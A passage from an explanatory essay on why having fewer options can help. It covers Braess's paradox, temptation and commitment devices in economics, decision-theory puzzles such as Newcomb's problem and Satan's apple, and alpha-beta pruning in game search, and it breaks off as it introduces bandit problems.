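The banned drivers are better off than before only if there are more than 1,000 of them. If 2,000 are banned, they take 75 minutes and the others take 60. Being exempt always saves time, and it saves more as the ban covers more drivers. If every driver but one is banned, the exempt driver takes about 40 minutes and the rest take 65.

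In a variant, removing a road helps one group and leaves the group that used it no worse off. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes a road that can carry 2,000 cars an hour. It serves 1,500 local drivers an hour, and 500 through drivers join them from a connecting road. The through drivers can also take a direct route, which takes 60 minutes. They keep joining the local road until queues there make their two routes equally slow, which adds 15 minutes to every trip on the local road. If the connecting road closes, the through drivers all take the direct route and still need 60 minutes, while the local drivers' trip falls from 45 minutes to 30.

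Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that Braess's paradox is likely to occur in a natural model of random networks, according to the review of earlier work in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026). The review also notes that one analysis of Braess's original network assumed that two pairs of roads have identical travel times, which is uncommon in practice. The textbook example has the same symmetry.

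Evidence from real road closures is weaker than the paradox's fame suggests. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* describes a model of Boston's road network that identified six possible closures that would reduce delays if drivers choose their routes selfishly, but this is a prediction. Seoul's demolition of the Cheonggye expressway in 2003 is often cited as a case of traffic speeding up after a road was removed, but the city's own account, Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment*, more modestly describes congestion as "not as severe as had been expected". Even a real improvement could have had another cause, such as commuters leaving their cars at home. Partly for this reason, *The loss of road capacity and self-compliance*, a study of the demolition, looked at changes in how people travelled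 as well as at traffic speeds.

A more carefully measured closure made traffic worse. In 2016 Paris shut the Voie Georges Pompidou, a one-way expressway through the centre. Bou Sleiman (2024) used road-sensor data to compare traffic before and after the closure, and traffic in the expressway's direction with traffic in the opposite direction. Average speeds fell by more than 15 percent both on nearby central streets and on the southern ring road, which was already congested. The closure pushed drivers onto crowded roads, whereas closing the link in the textbook example draws them away from crowded narrow roads.

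## Temptation: preferring a smaller set of options

In the games so far, players gained from losing an option because other people responded to the loss. A person acting alone can also gain from losing an option, if they want different things when they make a plan and when they carry it out. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who plans how quickly to consume a fixed stock of goods, and whose tastes and circumstances turn out exactly as expected. Strotz concluded that this person, if free to reconsider, would generally not stick to the plan.

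Temptation arises because the weight people give a future event can change as it approaches. For example, someone may care about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is their birthday, but care less because the date is a long way off. As the distance shrinks, how much they care can change, even though the date is still their birthday.

Suppose a person can have a treat worth 10 on Tuesday or one worth 15 on Wednesday. They give a weight of 1 to pleasures today, 0.6 to pleasures tomorrow and 0.5 to those the day after.

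On Monday: Tuesday's treat is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, Wednesday's 0.5 × 15 = 7.5

On Tuesday: Tuesday's treat is worth 10, Wednesday's 0.6 × 15 = 9

On Monday the person plans to wait, but on Tuesday they take the smaller treat, though they have learned nothing new. If the weights fell by the same proportion each day (1, 0.6, 0.36), Monday's comparison would be 6 against 5.4 and Tuesday's 10 against 9, so the person would prefer the smaller treat on both days. Strotz showed that only discounting at a constant rate guarantees this consistency.

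A person who doesn't foresee the reversal will keep making plans and dropping them. One who does foresee it has two strategies. The first is to precommit, by removing Tuesday's treat or attaching a penalty to it. By Monday's standard, this gains 1.5, because the person gets the treat worth 7.5 instead of the one worth 6. Strotz gives the example of choosing to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. If precommitment is impossible, the second strategy is to choose the best plan that one will actually follow. Suppose a third treat, worth 6.5, is available on Monday. Someone who knows they will give in on Tuesday should take it, because by waiting they would end up with 6 rather than 7.5.

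Whether precommitment makes the person better off depends on which day's standard we use, because on Tuesday they lose a treat worth 10 and are left with one worth 9. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of different individuals and doubted that it was meaningful to ask what "the consumer" wants in such cases. He also thought it irrational to carry out a plan today merely because it was best yesterday, though defenders of resolve disagree.

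### The cost of resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe temptation without splitting the person in two. Their diner chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. Each dish x has a long-run value u(x), which is what it is worth to the diner when nothing else is on the menu, and a temptation value v(x), which measures the pull it exerts at lunch. The value of a menu A is:

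U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The first term determines that the diner eats the dish with the highest sum of long-run value and temptation. The second term subtracts the temptation of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not the diner eats it. The value of a menu is therefore the long-run value of the chosen dish, minus the difference in temptation between the most tempting dish and the chosen one. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control.

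For the diner in the first section, salad was worth 4, fish 2 and a burger 1. This example adds temptation values of 0 for salad, 1 for fish and 4 for the burger.

| Menu | Dish eaten | Cost of self-control | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | Fish | 0 | 2 |
| Burger | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| Salad and fish | Salad | 1 | 3 |
| Salad and burger | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| All three | Burger | 0 | 1 |

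With salad and a burger on the menu, the burger's sum is 1 + 4 = 5 and the salad's is 4 + 0 = 4. The diner gives in, and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1, no more than a menu with only burgers. With salad and fish, the diner chooses the salad because its sum is 4 and the fish's is 3, but resisting the fish lowers the menu's value by 1, to 4 − 1 = 3.

The proof that extra options can't hurt fails at a different point for the burger than for the fish. The burger does harm because the diner ranks the dishes differently at lunch than in the morning. A diner with more self-control could keep it on the menu and still eat the salad. The fish does harm even though the diner never eats it, because having it on the menu makes the salad worth less.

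A temptation lowers the menu's value more the closer the diner comes to giving in. If the burger's long-run value stays at 1 while its temptation value t rises from 0, the menu of salad and burger is worth 4 − t until t reaches 3, and 1 from then on. A burger the diner only just resists therefore lowers the menu's value almost as much as one the diner eats.

Removing an option doesn't help if a more tempting one remains. When all three dishes are available, removing the fish leaves the value at 1, because the burger is still the most tempting dish. Removing the burger raises the value to 3, and removing the fish after that raises it to 4.

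### Set Betweenness

The formula follows from assumptions about how someone ranks menus. Three of them are standard in the theory of choice under risk: the ranking is complete and consistent, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third one doesn't reverse their order. The fourth, which Gul and Pesendorfer call *Set Betweenness*, makes room for temptation. Write A ≽ B when the person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, and A ∪ B for the menu that contains everything on either. Then:

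if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

The combined menu is never better than the better of the two menus or worse than the worse one. The diner's values satisfy this rule for salad (4), salad and fish (3), and fish (2), and also for salad (4), salad and burger (1), and burger (1). An agent without temptation would value the combined menu just as much as the better one.

The reasoning behind the axiom is that a dish nobody eats can't make a menu better, and that only the most tempting dish does harm. If the diner would choose a dish from A when offered the combined menu, then A alone is at least as good, because the diner could eat the same dish with no more temptation. If the most tempting dish is in B, then the combined menu is at least as good as B alone, because it offers everything in B and is no more tempting.

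Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a ranking satisfies the four assumptions exactly when the formula reproduces it for some u and v. A person's morning choices between menus therefore show what they value and what tempts them.

In the limiting case where self-control is too hard to use, the diner always eats the most tempting dish and judges the result by u. This diner behaves like Strotz's planner and gets 2 instead of 3 from the menu of salad and fish. The two theories make different predictions about people who can resist. Someone like Strotz's planner would want to remove only dishes they expect to eat, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would also want to remove some they expect to refuse.

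They also differ on who gains from removing an option. Strotz's earlier and later selves disagree, so removing it can't be a clear improvement for both. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has one unchanging ranking, which already takes temptation into account, and is clearly better off without the burger. But that conclusion depends on judging the whole day by the morning ranking.

### Keeping options open

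In 1979 the economist David Kreps used rankings of menus to describe the opposite wish, to keep options open. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) explain in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that Kreps's chooser is unsure what they will want later and values a menu by the average of what they will get from it once they know. Adding an item can't lower that average, so monotonicity holds. A menu of two is often strictly better than either item alone, as it was for the person who kept both cocoa and lemonade until they knew the weather.

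Set Betweenness rules out preferring a combined menu to both of its parts. Real people often have to weigh the benefit of having more options against the temptation those options cause. Having lemonade as well as cocoa was worth 0.5, so if the lemonade caused more than 0.5 worth of temptation, the person would do better without it. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people don't precommit more often.

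Dekel and colleagues object that the axiom excludes common kinds of temptation too. For example, a dieter wants to eat broccoli but craves something salty on half of all days and something sweet on the other half. Broccoli is worth 3 and any snack is worth 0. If the only snack in the house is chocolate cake, the dieter gives in on the sweet days and averages 1.5. If the only snack is potato chips, the dieter gives in on the salty days and again averages 1.5. With both snacks available, the dieter gives in every day and gets 0. The combined menu is then worse than either smaller menu, which Set Betweenness forbids. Even a dieter who always resisted might find two snacks more tiring to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged that temptation might accumulate or vary at random, but set these cases aside to keep their model simple.

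In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, adding a lesser temptation helps. A dieter with ice cream in the house may want low-fat frozen yogurt as a compromise. Suppose broccoli and ice cream have the same values as the salad and the burger, yogurt has a long-run value of 3 and a temptation value of 3, and the dieter feels tempted on only half of all days. Broccoli and ice cream together are worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Adding yogurt raises the value to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3, because the dieter eats yogurt instead of ice cream on tempted days. Removing the yogurt would help only if the ice cream were removed too.

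The original model can't explain this dieter, who eats the broccoli on some days and the yogurt on others. Without uncertainty, a dieter either always prefers the broccoli at mealtime or never does. If the dieter always prefers it, putting yogurt on the menu can only add temptation, and if the dieter never does, adding broccoli to a menu of yogurt adds nothing.

Dekel and colleagues replace Set Betweenness with two weaker conditions. The first is that every menu contains some item that the person would be at least as happy to have alone. The second is based on the idea that an item that improves a menu must sometimes be chosen. If it is chosen in place of something better, the person would strictly prefer to have only the better item. These conditions lead to a formula that averages over several possible temptations, some of which may occur together. Uncertainty about which temptations will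 occur also explains why people sometimes restrict themselves more than they turn out to need, and sometimes not enough to change what they do.

### A story worth a dollar or two

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) tested whether people want to remove temptations that they expect to resist. The experiment used gossip because participants could not easily satisfy that temptation elsewhere. Each of the 120 participants wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining account. Participants then spent 45 minutes watching a number that changed every second. At five random moments they had to enter the last number they had seen, for 2 dollars per correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task was paid for only four of the five answers.

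Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. A person who expects to give in should value the free choice no more than guaranteed access. Someone who expects to resist, but only with effort, should rank the free choice between the other two. Toussaert gave everyone at least a 50 percent chance of getting the free choice, however they had ranked it, to see what people did in the situation they had hoped to avoid.

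The most common ranking, given by 36 percent of participants, put no access first, free choice second and certain access last. Only 2.5 percent gave the ranking expected of people who think they will give in, fewer than the 7.7 percent that random ranking would produce. Of the 43 people who gave the most common ranking, 27 ended up with the free choice, and only one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had that choice. This matched the group's predictions. When Toussaert asked them to guess what a person with the same ranking would do, 42 of the 43 expected that person to resist.

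This supports Gul and Pesendorfer's account over Strotz's, at least for a mild temptation. Toussaert also asked participants how many cents they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get an arrangement they had ranked higher. Among the 43, 58 percent would give up something to replace the free choice with no access, but the average amount was small, worth about 14 cents. Counting only people who would give up money or do extra work for each step in their ranking reduces the group from 36 to 23 percent of participants. About a third had first ranked the free choice highest, as Kreps's theory allows, and this share fell by half when they had to give up money or do extra work for it.

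Weaker evidence suggests that resisting hurt performance. About 52 percent of those with no access answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 percent of those with a free choice. People's rankings had affected which arrangement they got, and once Toussaert adjusted for this, the difference remained about as large but was only marginally significant.

### Locked savings and harsher pay

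The best-known field trial of a commitment device tested a savings account in the Philippines. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a rural bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their money away until they reached a date or a savings amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so it differed only in the restriction. Of the clients offered the account, 202 (28 percent) opened one.

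After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined it, had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than a control group, or about 81 percent of their starting balance. The estimate is imprecise (standard error 244 pesos), and Ashraf and colleagues couldn't distinguish the average gain from that of a third group, whom the bank had only encouraged to save. The results are clearer for the share of clients who increased their savings at all, which is less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was 10 percentage points higher with the offer than in the control group, and about 6 points higher than in the group that received only encouragement.

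The survey tested for the kind of conflict that Strotz described by asking people whether they would take a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later, first for the near future and then for dates six months away. Women who were impatient only about the near future were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account. The effect for men was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month trial with full-time data-entry workers in India (102 of them, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*). The workers normally earned a fixed rate for each accurate entry. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target, and they earned the usual rate if they reached it but only half if they fell short. A target could never raise a worker's pay for the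 same output, so a worker with no self-control problem had no reason to set one.

Workers nevertheless chose a target 36 percent of the time. Output rose by 6 percent among those who accepted one, about as much as if the rate had risen by 18 percent. They could still slack off, but doing so cost them more pay.

A second part of the trial links the choice of targets to impatience. Everyone was paid weekly, but on randomly assigned days, and output was 8 percent higher on payday than at the start of the pay week. Workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were 49 percent more likely to choose targets. This link grew stronger with experience, which suggests that they were learning about themselves and had not simply misunderstood the contract. Demand for targets was about the same the evening before work as on the morning itself, whereas Strotz's theory predicts more demand the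 evening before. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers may have valued flexibility in the evening because they didn't yet know how the commute and the network would be the next day.

### When commitments fail

Many people who accept commitments don't keep them. The account in the Philippine savings trial prevented withdrawals but didn't require deposits. Half the accounts never received a deposit after the opening one, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within a year.

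John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied an account meant to fix this, also in the Philippines. Half of the 913 participants were offered an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty of their own choosing for missing them. By the date of their savings goal, this group had saved an average of 429 pesos more than a control group, compared with 148 pesos more for a group offered an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55 percent of those who opened the account with regular deposits defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after opening, so most of these people paid the penalty without having saved much.

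A penalty can make matters worse, as the example of the Tuesday and Wednesday treats shows. On Tuesday the early treat is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so a penalty has to be more than 1 to work. If on Monday the person expects to give Wednesday a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.6, they expect waiting to be worth 9.75, and a penalty of 0.5 looks sufficient. On Tuesday they take the early treat anyway and end up with 9.5 instead of 10. Someone unaware of their weakness wouldn't have set a penalty, and someone who fully understood it would have set a larger one. John's data fit this explanation. The people who best understood their own impatience were less likely to open the account, chose higher penalties if they did, and defaulted less.

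This risk comes only with penalties, because people can't give in and pay for an option that has been removed. John's survey of earlier trials found that success rates well below 50 percent were common. In one of these trials, smokers put money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66 percent of those who signed up failed the test. John cautions that people may gain from trying even when they fail. The workers in Kaur and colleagues' study did much better. They chose modest targets for themselves, and the experimenters set large stakes.

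It is also unclear how many people want commitments. According to *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, behavioural economists created most of the formal commitment devices, and these remain fairly small in scale. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59 percent of participants chose commitment when it was free, but almost nobody did when it cost 25 cents.

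Some of the observed demand for commitment is noise. In Toussaert's experiment, half of the participants ranked the arrangements in a way that conflicted at least once with what they would pay for them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that penalized them for going too seldom. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted also took a contract that penalized them for going too often.

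## Whether a rational agent needs its options removed

The savers, smokers and gym members in those trials had reason to want fewer options if they expected to choose badly later. An agent that feels no temptation, never changes its values and never makes a mistake usually gains nothing by binding itself if it acts alone. It can work out the best plan at the start, and each step will still be the best choice when the time comes. Philosophers have found exceptions, but they disagree about whether these show a real need for binding or a fault in the standard way of deciding.

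### Satan's Apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers to the case. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 0.5 to Eve, the second is a quarter and is worth 0.25, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden, which is worth −10 to her. Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, and gets through them all in two minutes. Eve is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she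 will be expelled whether or not she takes the first piece, and if she is going to take only finitely many, taking the first won't get her expelled. Either way she gains 0.5 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0.

If Eve could irrevocably commit herself to taking only the first million pieces, she would keep the Garden and get almost the whole apple. Merely planning to stop there would not help, Arntzenius and colleagues argue, because she could reconsider when the next piece arrives, and taking it would still be better than refusing it. The commitment also has to be extremely reliable, because if Eve had even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the rest, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

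The example depends on there being infinitely many pieces. If Satan cut only 1,000 pieces and punished Eve for taking all of them, she would take 999 and refuse the last. With infinitely many, no single piece determines whether she is punished. The proof that extra options can't hurt relies on comparing the best option in one set with the best in another, but Eve has no best complete plan, since taking a million pieces is slightly worse than taking a million and one.

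Another of their puzzles involves only two decisions but needs prizes of unlimited size. The values of two lottery tickets, A and B, are linked so that whichever one a player learns, the other ticket is worth more on average. For example, if A is worth 4 dollars, B is worth 8 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 4/7, which averages about 4.57. The player learns A's value and may pay a cent to receive B's value minus A's. The player then forgets A's value, learns B's, and may pay a cent to receive A's value minus B's. Each payment looks worthwhile, but the two differences cancel out, so a player who makes both payments is certain to lose two cents. A player who could commit in advance would refuse both offers.

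### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case, which involves neither infinities nor memory loss, in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with a fallible predictor. An agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque one containing either a million dollars or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

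*Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whatever it contains, so a causal decision theorist takes both. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by the outcome one should expect on learning that one had done it, and recommends taking one box. The average winnings are very different:

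both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

A causal decision theorist that hears about the game before the predictor acts will want to lose the option of taking both boxes, because losing it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box. It would pay up to 979,000 dollars to bind itself in this way. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* treats the value of binding at this stage as uncontroversial. After the prediction, the agent would pay nothing, since binding could then only cost it 1,000 dollars. In a variant from Meacham's 2009 draft of *Binding and Its Consequences*, the predictor acts before the agent is born, so binding always comes too late.

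Removing the option helps because someone else responds to it, as with the steering wheel in Chicken. But this predictor responds to what the agent *will* do, whether or not it could do otherwise. An agent that was sure to leave the 1,000 dollars behind would usually find the opaque box full, even with both options still open.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an agent that pays to have options removed, even though it could decline them for free. A seller offers the agent two boxes at a dollar each, and the agent may buy one or neither. She has already put 3 dollars in each box she predicted the agent would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, so any box the agent buys contains money only a quarter of the time, and the agent loses 25 cents on average. But the agent is a causal decision theorist, so it treats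 the contents as fixed when it chooses. At least one box must contain money, so at least one has a 50 percent chance or better of containing 3 dollars. Buying that box seems to offer an average profit of at least 50 cents, so the agent buys it.

Now suppose that the day before the sale, the seller offers to withdraw the boxes for 20 cents. The agent foresees that it will buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

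Evidential decision theorists sometimes need binding too. Meacham discusses a case in which the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. Whichever prediction it hears, the Red Sox bet looks better by a dollar, so an evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox and loses 7 dollars on average over the ten games. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictions, backs the Yankees and makes 7 dollars on average. The evidential decision theorist would choose to commit to the Yankees before hearing the predictions.

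### Binding as an ability

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and that binding would still help her. Their argument has three premises:

- Rationality applies to individual decisions, each made at a particular time, and not to whole sequences.
- In each decision, an agent should treat as fixed anything that its choice cannot influence.
- With everything else fixed, taking the next piece is better than refusing it.

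If these are true, none of Eve's choices is irrational. In their words, such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". To make this easier to accept, they hand Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about her welfare. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The advisers ruin Eve together, but it is hard to say which of them made a mistake.

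Schwarz applies similar reasoning to Newcomb's problem. A rational agent that can bind itself before the prediction will end up taking one box, but it won't *decide* to do so when the time comes, because it has already turned its later self into an automaton that carries out a plan.

This view also weakens a common way of showing that someone's preferences are irrational. A *money pump* is a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent worse off. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, agents like Eve are vulnerable to one even though their preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that money-pump arguments are invalid if binding and the other proposed solutions fail.

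Meacham agrees that being able to bind oneself is useful, but denies that lacking this ability excuses the standard theory's bad results. If Eve could bind herself, she would have extra options and so face a different decision problem. Doing well in that problem would not justify the theory's results in the original one. Omniscience would also be useful, but a theory's bad results still count against it even if omniscient agents would avoid them.

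Meacham does accept a narrower excuse, that Eve's ruin would not count against the decision rule she follows if *no* rule could save her without binding. So an agent's gaining from binding does not by itself show that it decides badly. There must also be a rule that does better with the same options, and Meacham thinks such rules exist. Even then, he counts Eve's ruin as only one reason against the standard theory, to be weighed with everything else.

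### Keeping the option and declining it

One such rule is to make a plan and stick to it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* defines *resoluteness* as a willingness to follow a plan even when it conflicts with one's current preferences. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a theory of this kind in 1990. Its supporters deny that a rational agent must always do what looks best at the moment of choice. They argue that some plans lead to better results than a series of choices that each look best at the time, and that a rational agent can adopt such a plan and carry it out. If both claims are true, an agent can have the benefits of commitment while keeping all its options, and paying to remove them may be, as Andreou puts it, "needlessly roundabout".

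The second claim is the disputed one. Andreou reviews two kinds of argument for it. One is that it can be rational not to reopen a question one has settled. The other is that we should assess ways of deliberating rather than single acts, and that people do better with a way of deliberating that lets them keep to their plans. In practice, suitable commitment devices can also be hard to find, and a procrastinator may put off looking for one.

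A resolute Eve plans to take a million pieces and then stops. Arntzenius and colleagues would ask why she refuses the next piece, since taking it would not make her worse off. Her reason has to be the plan itself, because one more piece would not get her expelled from the Garden.

Willpower alone would not give Eve that reason. Meacham points out that an agent who always follows the standard theory gains nothing from being able to stick to plans. If a plan agrees with the theory, the agent would have carried it out anyway, and if it doesn't, carrying it out means abandoning the theory. Willpower therefore helps Eve only if she also changes her view of what is rational.

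In Newcomb's problem, resolving to take only one box works as well as being bound to do so, if the agent resolves before the prediction and the predictor recognises the resolve. An agent that first hears of the game after the prediction has no earlier plan to keep.

### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* covers this agent too. Under this theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, rather than which act would. They argue that an accurate predictor must have a model of the agent's procedure, so the prediction and the choice match, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it should therefore also imagine that the predictor foresaw this. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one, without having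 planned to or bound itself in advance.

They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had, which avoids the need to arrange the binding. They admit that the theory lacks a satisfactory general account of how to reason about what would happen if a procedure gave a different output for the same input, which is as impossible as a sum having a different answer.

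Under *cohesive decision theory*, Meacham's own example of a better rule, an agent should at each point follow the strategy with the highest expected value according to its *initial* beliefs and values. This allows Eve to stop after a million pieces even if she never planned to. McClennen's stricter rule requires her to stop if that was her plan.

According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent can act as it would ideally have committed itself to act only if it chooses a rule instead of a single act and stops conditioning on what it has observed. Ignoring an observation is hardest to defend when the agent can see exactly what it will lose by following its policy.

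### Acts known to be worse

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million dollars. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents who would take it seldom see a full box. The forum post *Why one-box?* notes that two-boxers can agree that a one-boxing agent is the best type to be. They can still maintain that leaving the $1,000 is a mistake when the million is in plain sight.

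The cost can be much higher. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent a million dollars, unless the agent pays her 1,000. She does this only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that, when facing agents who would refuse, she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time. A policy of refusing then costs 900 dollars on average, and a policy of paying costs 1,000. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent that has received the blackmail letter and knows the blackmailer has made an error, so that agent loses a million dollars instead of 1,000.

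Policies can also go wrong because the agent might not follow them. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there. Removing the option of drinking would make the trip safe, because she would no longer have to rely on herself to follow the strategy.

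Schwarz doubts that one-boxers do better in general. In a case called *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for agents who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone now takes both, but the original game's one-boxers get 1,000 dollars and its two-boxers get 1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because it rewards agents for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz replies that each game favours agents with a particular disposition, and that nobody knows which game they are more likely to face. A commenter on the post answered that people often reward those they judge to be trustworthy, while demons of this kind are rare. That seems right about ordinary life, but then the case for a policy depends on who makes the prediction.

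### What an outsider can check

An agent that had made itself unable to pay the blackmailer would lose the same million if she went ahead by mistake. The advantage of removing the option is that she may find the agent's inability to pay easier to believe than its intention to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only in return for 1,000 dollars, which the hitchhiker can't pay until they arrive. Nothing forces the hitchhiker to pay once they are there. This driver can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy, so a hitchhiker who is resolved to pay gets a lift. If the driver could only guess, honest and dishonest hitchhikers would get lifts equally often, but only the honest ones would pay the 1,000 dollars. If the hitchhiker could transfer the money by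 phone before getting in, though, the driver would only have to check that it had arrived.

Some agents are easier to predict than hitchhikers. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that anyone who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict its behaviour perfectly. But an outsider who wants to check in this way that the program will refuse to pay a blackmailer needs both the code and the exact inputs it will receive. The outsider can confirm that the program is unable to pay just by checking that it has no access to money.

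## Pruning and action masking in search and learning

Eve and the players of Newcomb's problem could work out what each option was worth without effort. A chess program needs computation to examine each move, and a program that learns by trial and error needs attempts to find out what its options are worth. Both can therefore do better with fewer options, even when no one else reacts to those options and temptation plays no part. The risk of discarding an option depends on whether the program can prove that it was not the best one or the designer is only guessing.

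### Alpha-beta pruning

To choose a move, a simple chess program looks at each of its moves, each reply, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions it reaches, giving higher scores to those that are better for the program, and assumes the opponent will always choose the reply with the lowest score. In this example, the program has three moves, and the opponent has three replies to each.

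| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 6 | 5 |
| B | 3, 8, 9 | 3 |
| C | 4, 6, 8 | 4 |

The program should play A. *Alpha-beta pruning* finds this out without examining all nine positions:

- The program examines all three replies to A, which guarantees 5.
- The first reply to B leads to 3. The opponent can hold B to 3 or less, so B can't beat A, and the program skips the other two replies.
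- The first reply to C leads to 4, so the program skips the rest of C as well.

The program has examined five positions, and the four it skipped could not have changed its choice, whatever their scores. The saving depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it starts with B, then tries C and then A, each new reply scores higher than the best guarantee so far, so it has to examine all nine positions to reach the same choice, A.

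With b moves in every position, a full search d moves deep examines b^d final positions. If alpha-beta always tries the best move first, and d is even, it examines only:

2b^(d/2) − 1

The exponent halves because the program needs only one good reply to reject a bad move, so it has to consider every alternative on only about half the levels. Chess has about 35 moves per position. A full search eight moves deep would examine about 2.25 trillion final positions, while alpha-beta could examine as few as 3 million, twice as many as a full search four moves deep. At best, alpha-beta lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same computation.

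Real programs came fairly close to this. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At deeply searched positions where the program could cut the search short, the first move it tried was enough to do so over 90 to 95 percent of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, where most positions lie, the figure was roughly 90 percent for chess and checkers and 75 percent for Othello.

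Alpha-beta pruning leaves every move legal, so it doesn't shrink the option set. It helps because the program can use the saved computation to look further ahead. It guarantees only that the program will choose the same move as a full search with the same scores, so wrong scores can still lead to a bad move.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought of alpha-beta in 1956, when Alex Bernstein of IBM described a plan for a chess program, but Bernstein was not convinced. His program instead used rules of thumb to pick seven moves in each position and ignored the rest. Four moves deep, this leaves 2,401 final positions instead of 1.5 million, but the program can never play the best move if the rules rank it eighth. The chance of discarding a right move also grows with depth. If the rules keep the right move 95 percent of the time at each step, independently, they keep all four right moves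 in a four-move line only 81 percent of the time.

### Why more actions make learning harder

A chess program can use the rules to work out where a move leads, but a learner often has to try an action to find out what it is worth. The simplest model of this is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A learner has T pulls to divide among K machines, or *arms*, whose average payouts it doesn't know. Its *regret* is how much less it earns on average than it would have by always pulling the best arm.

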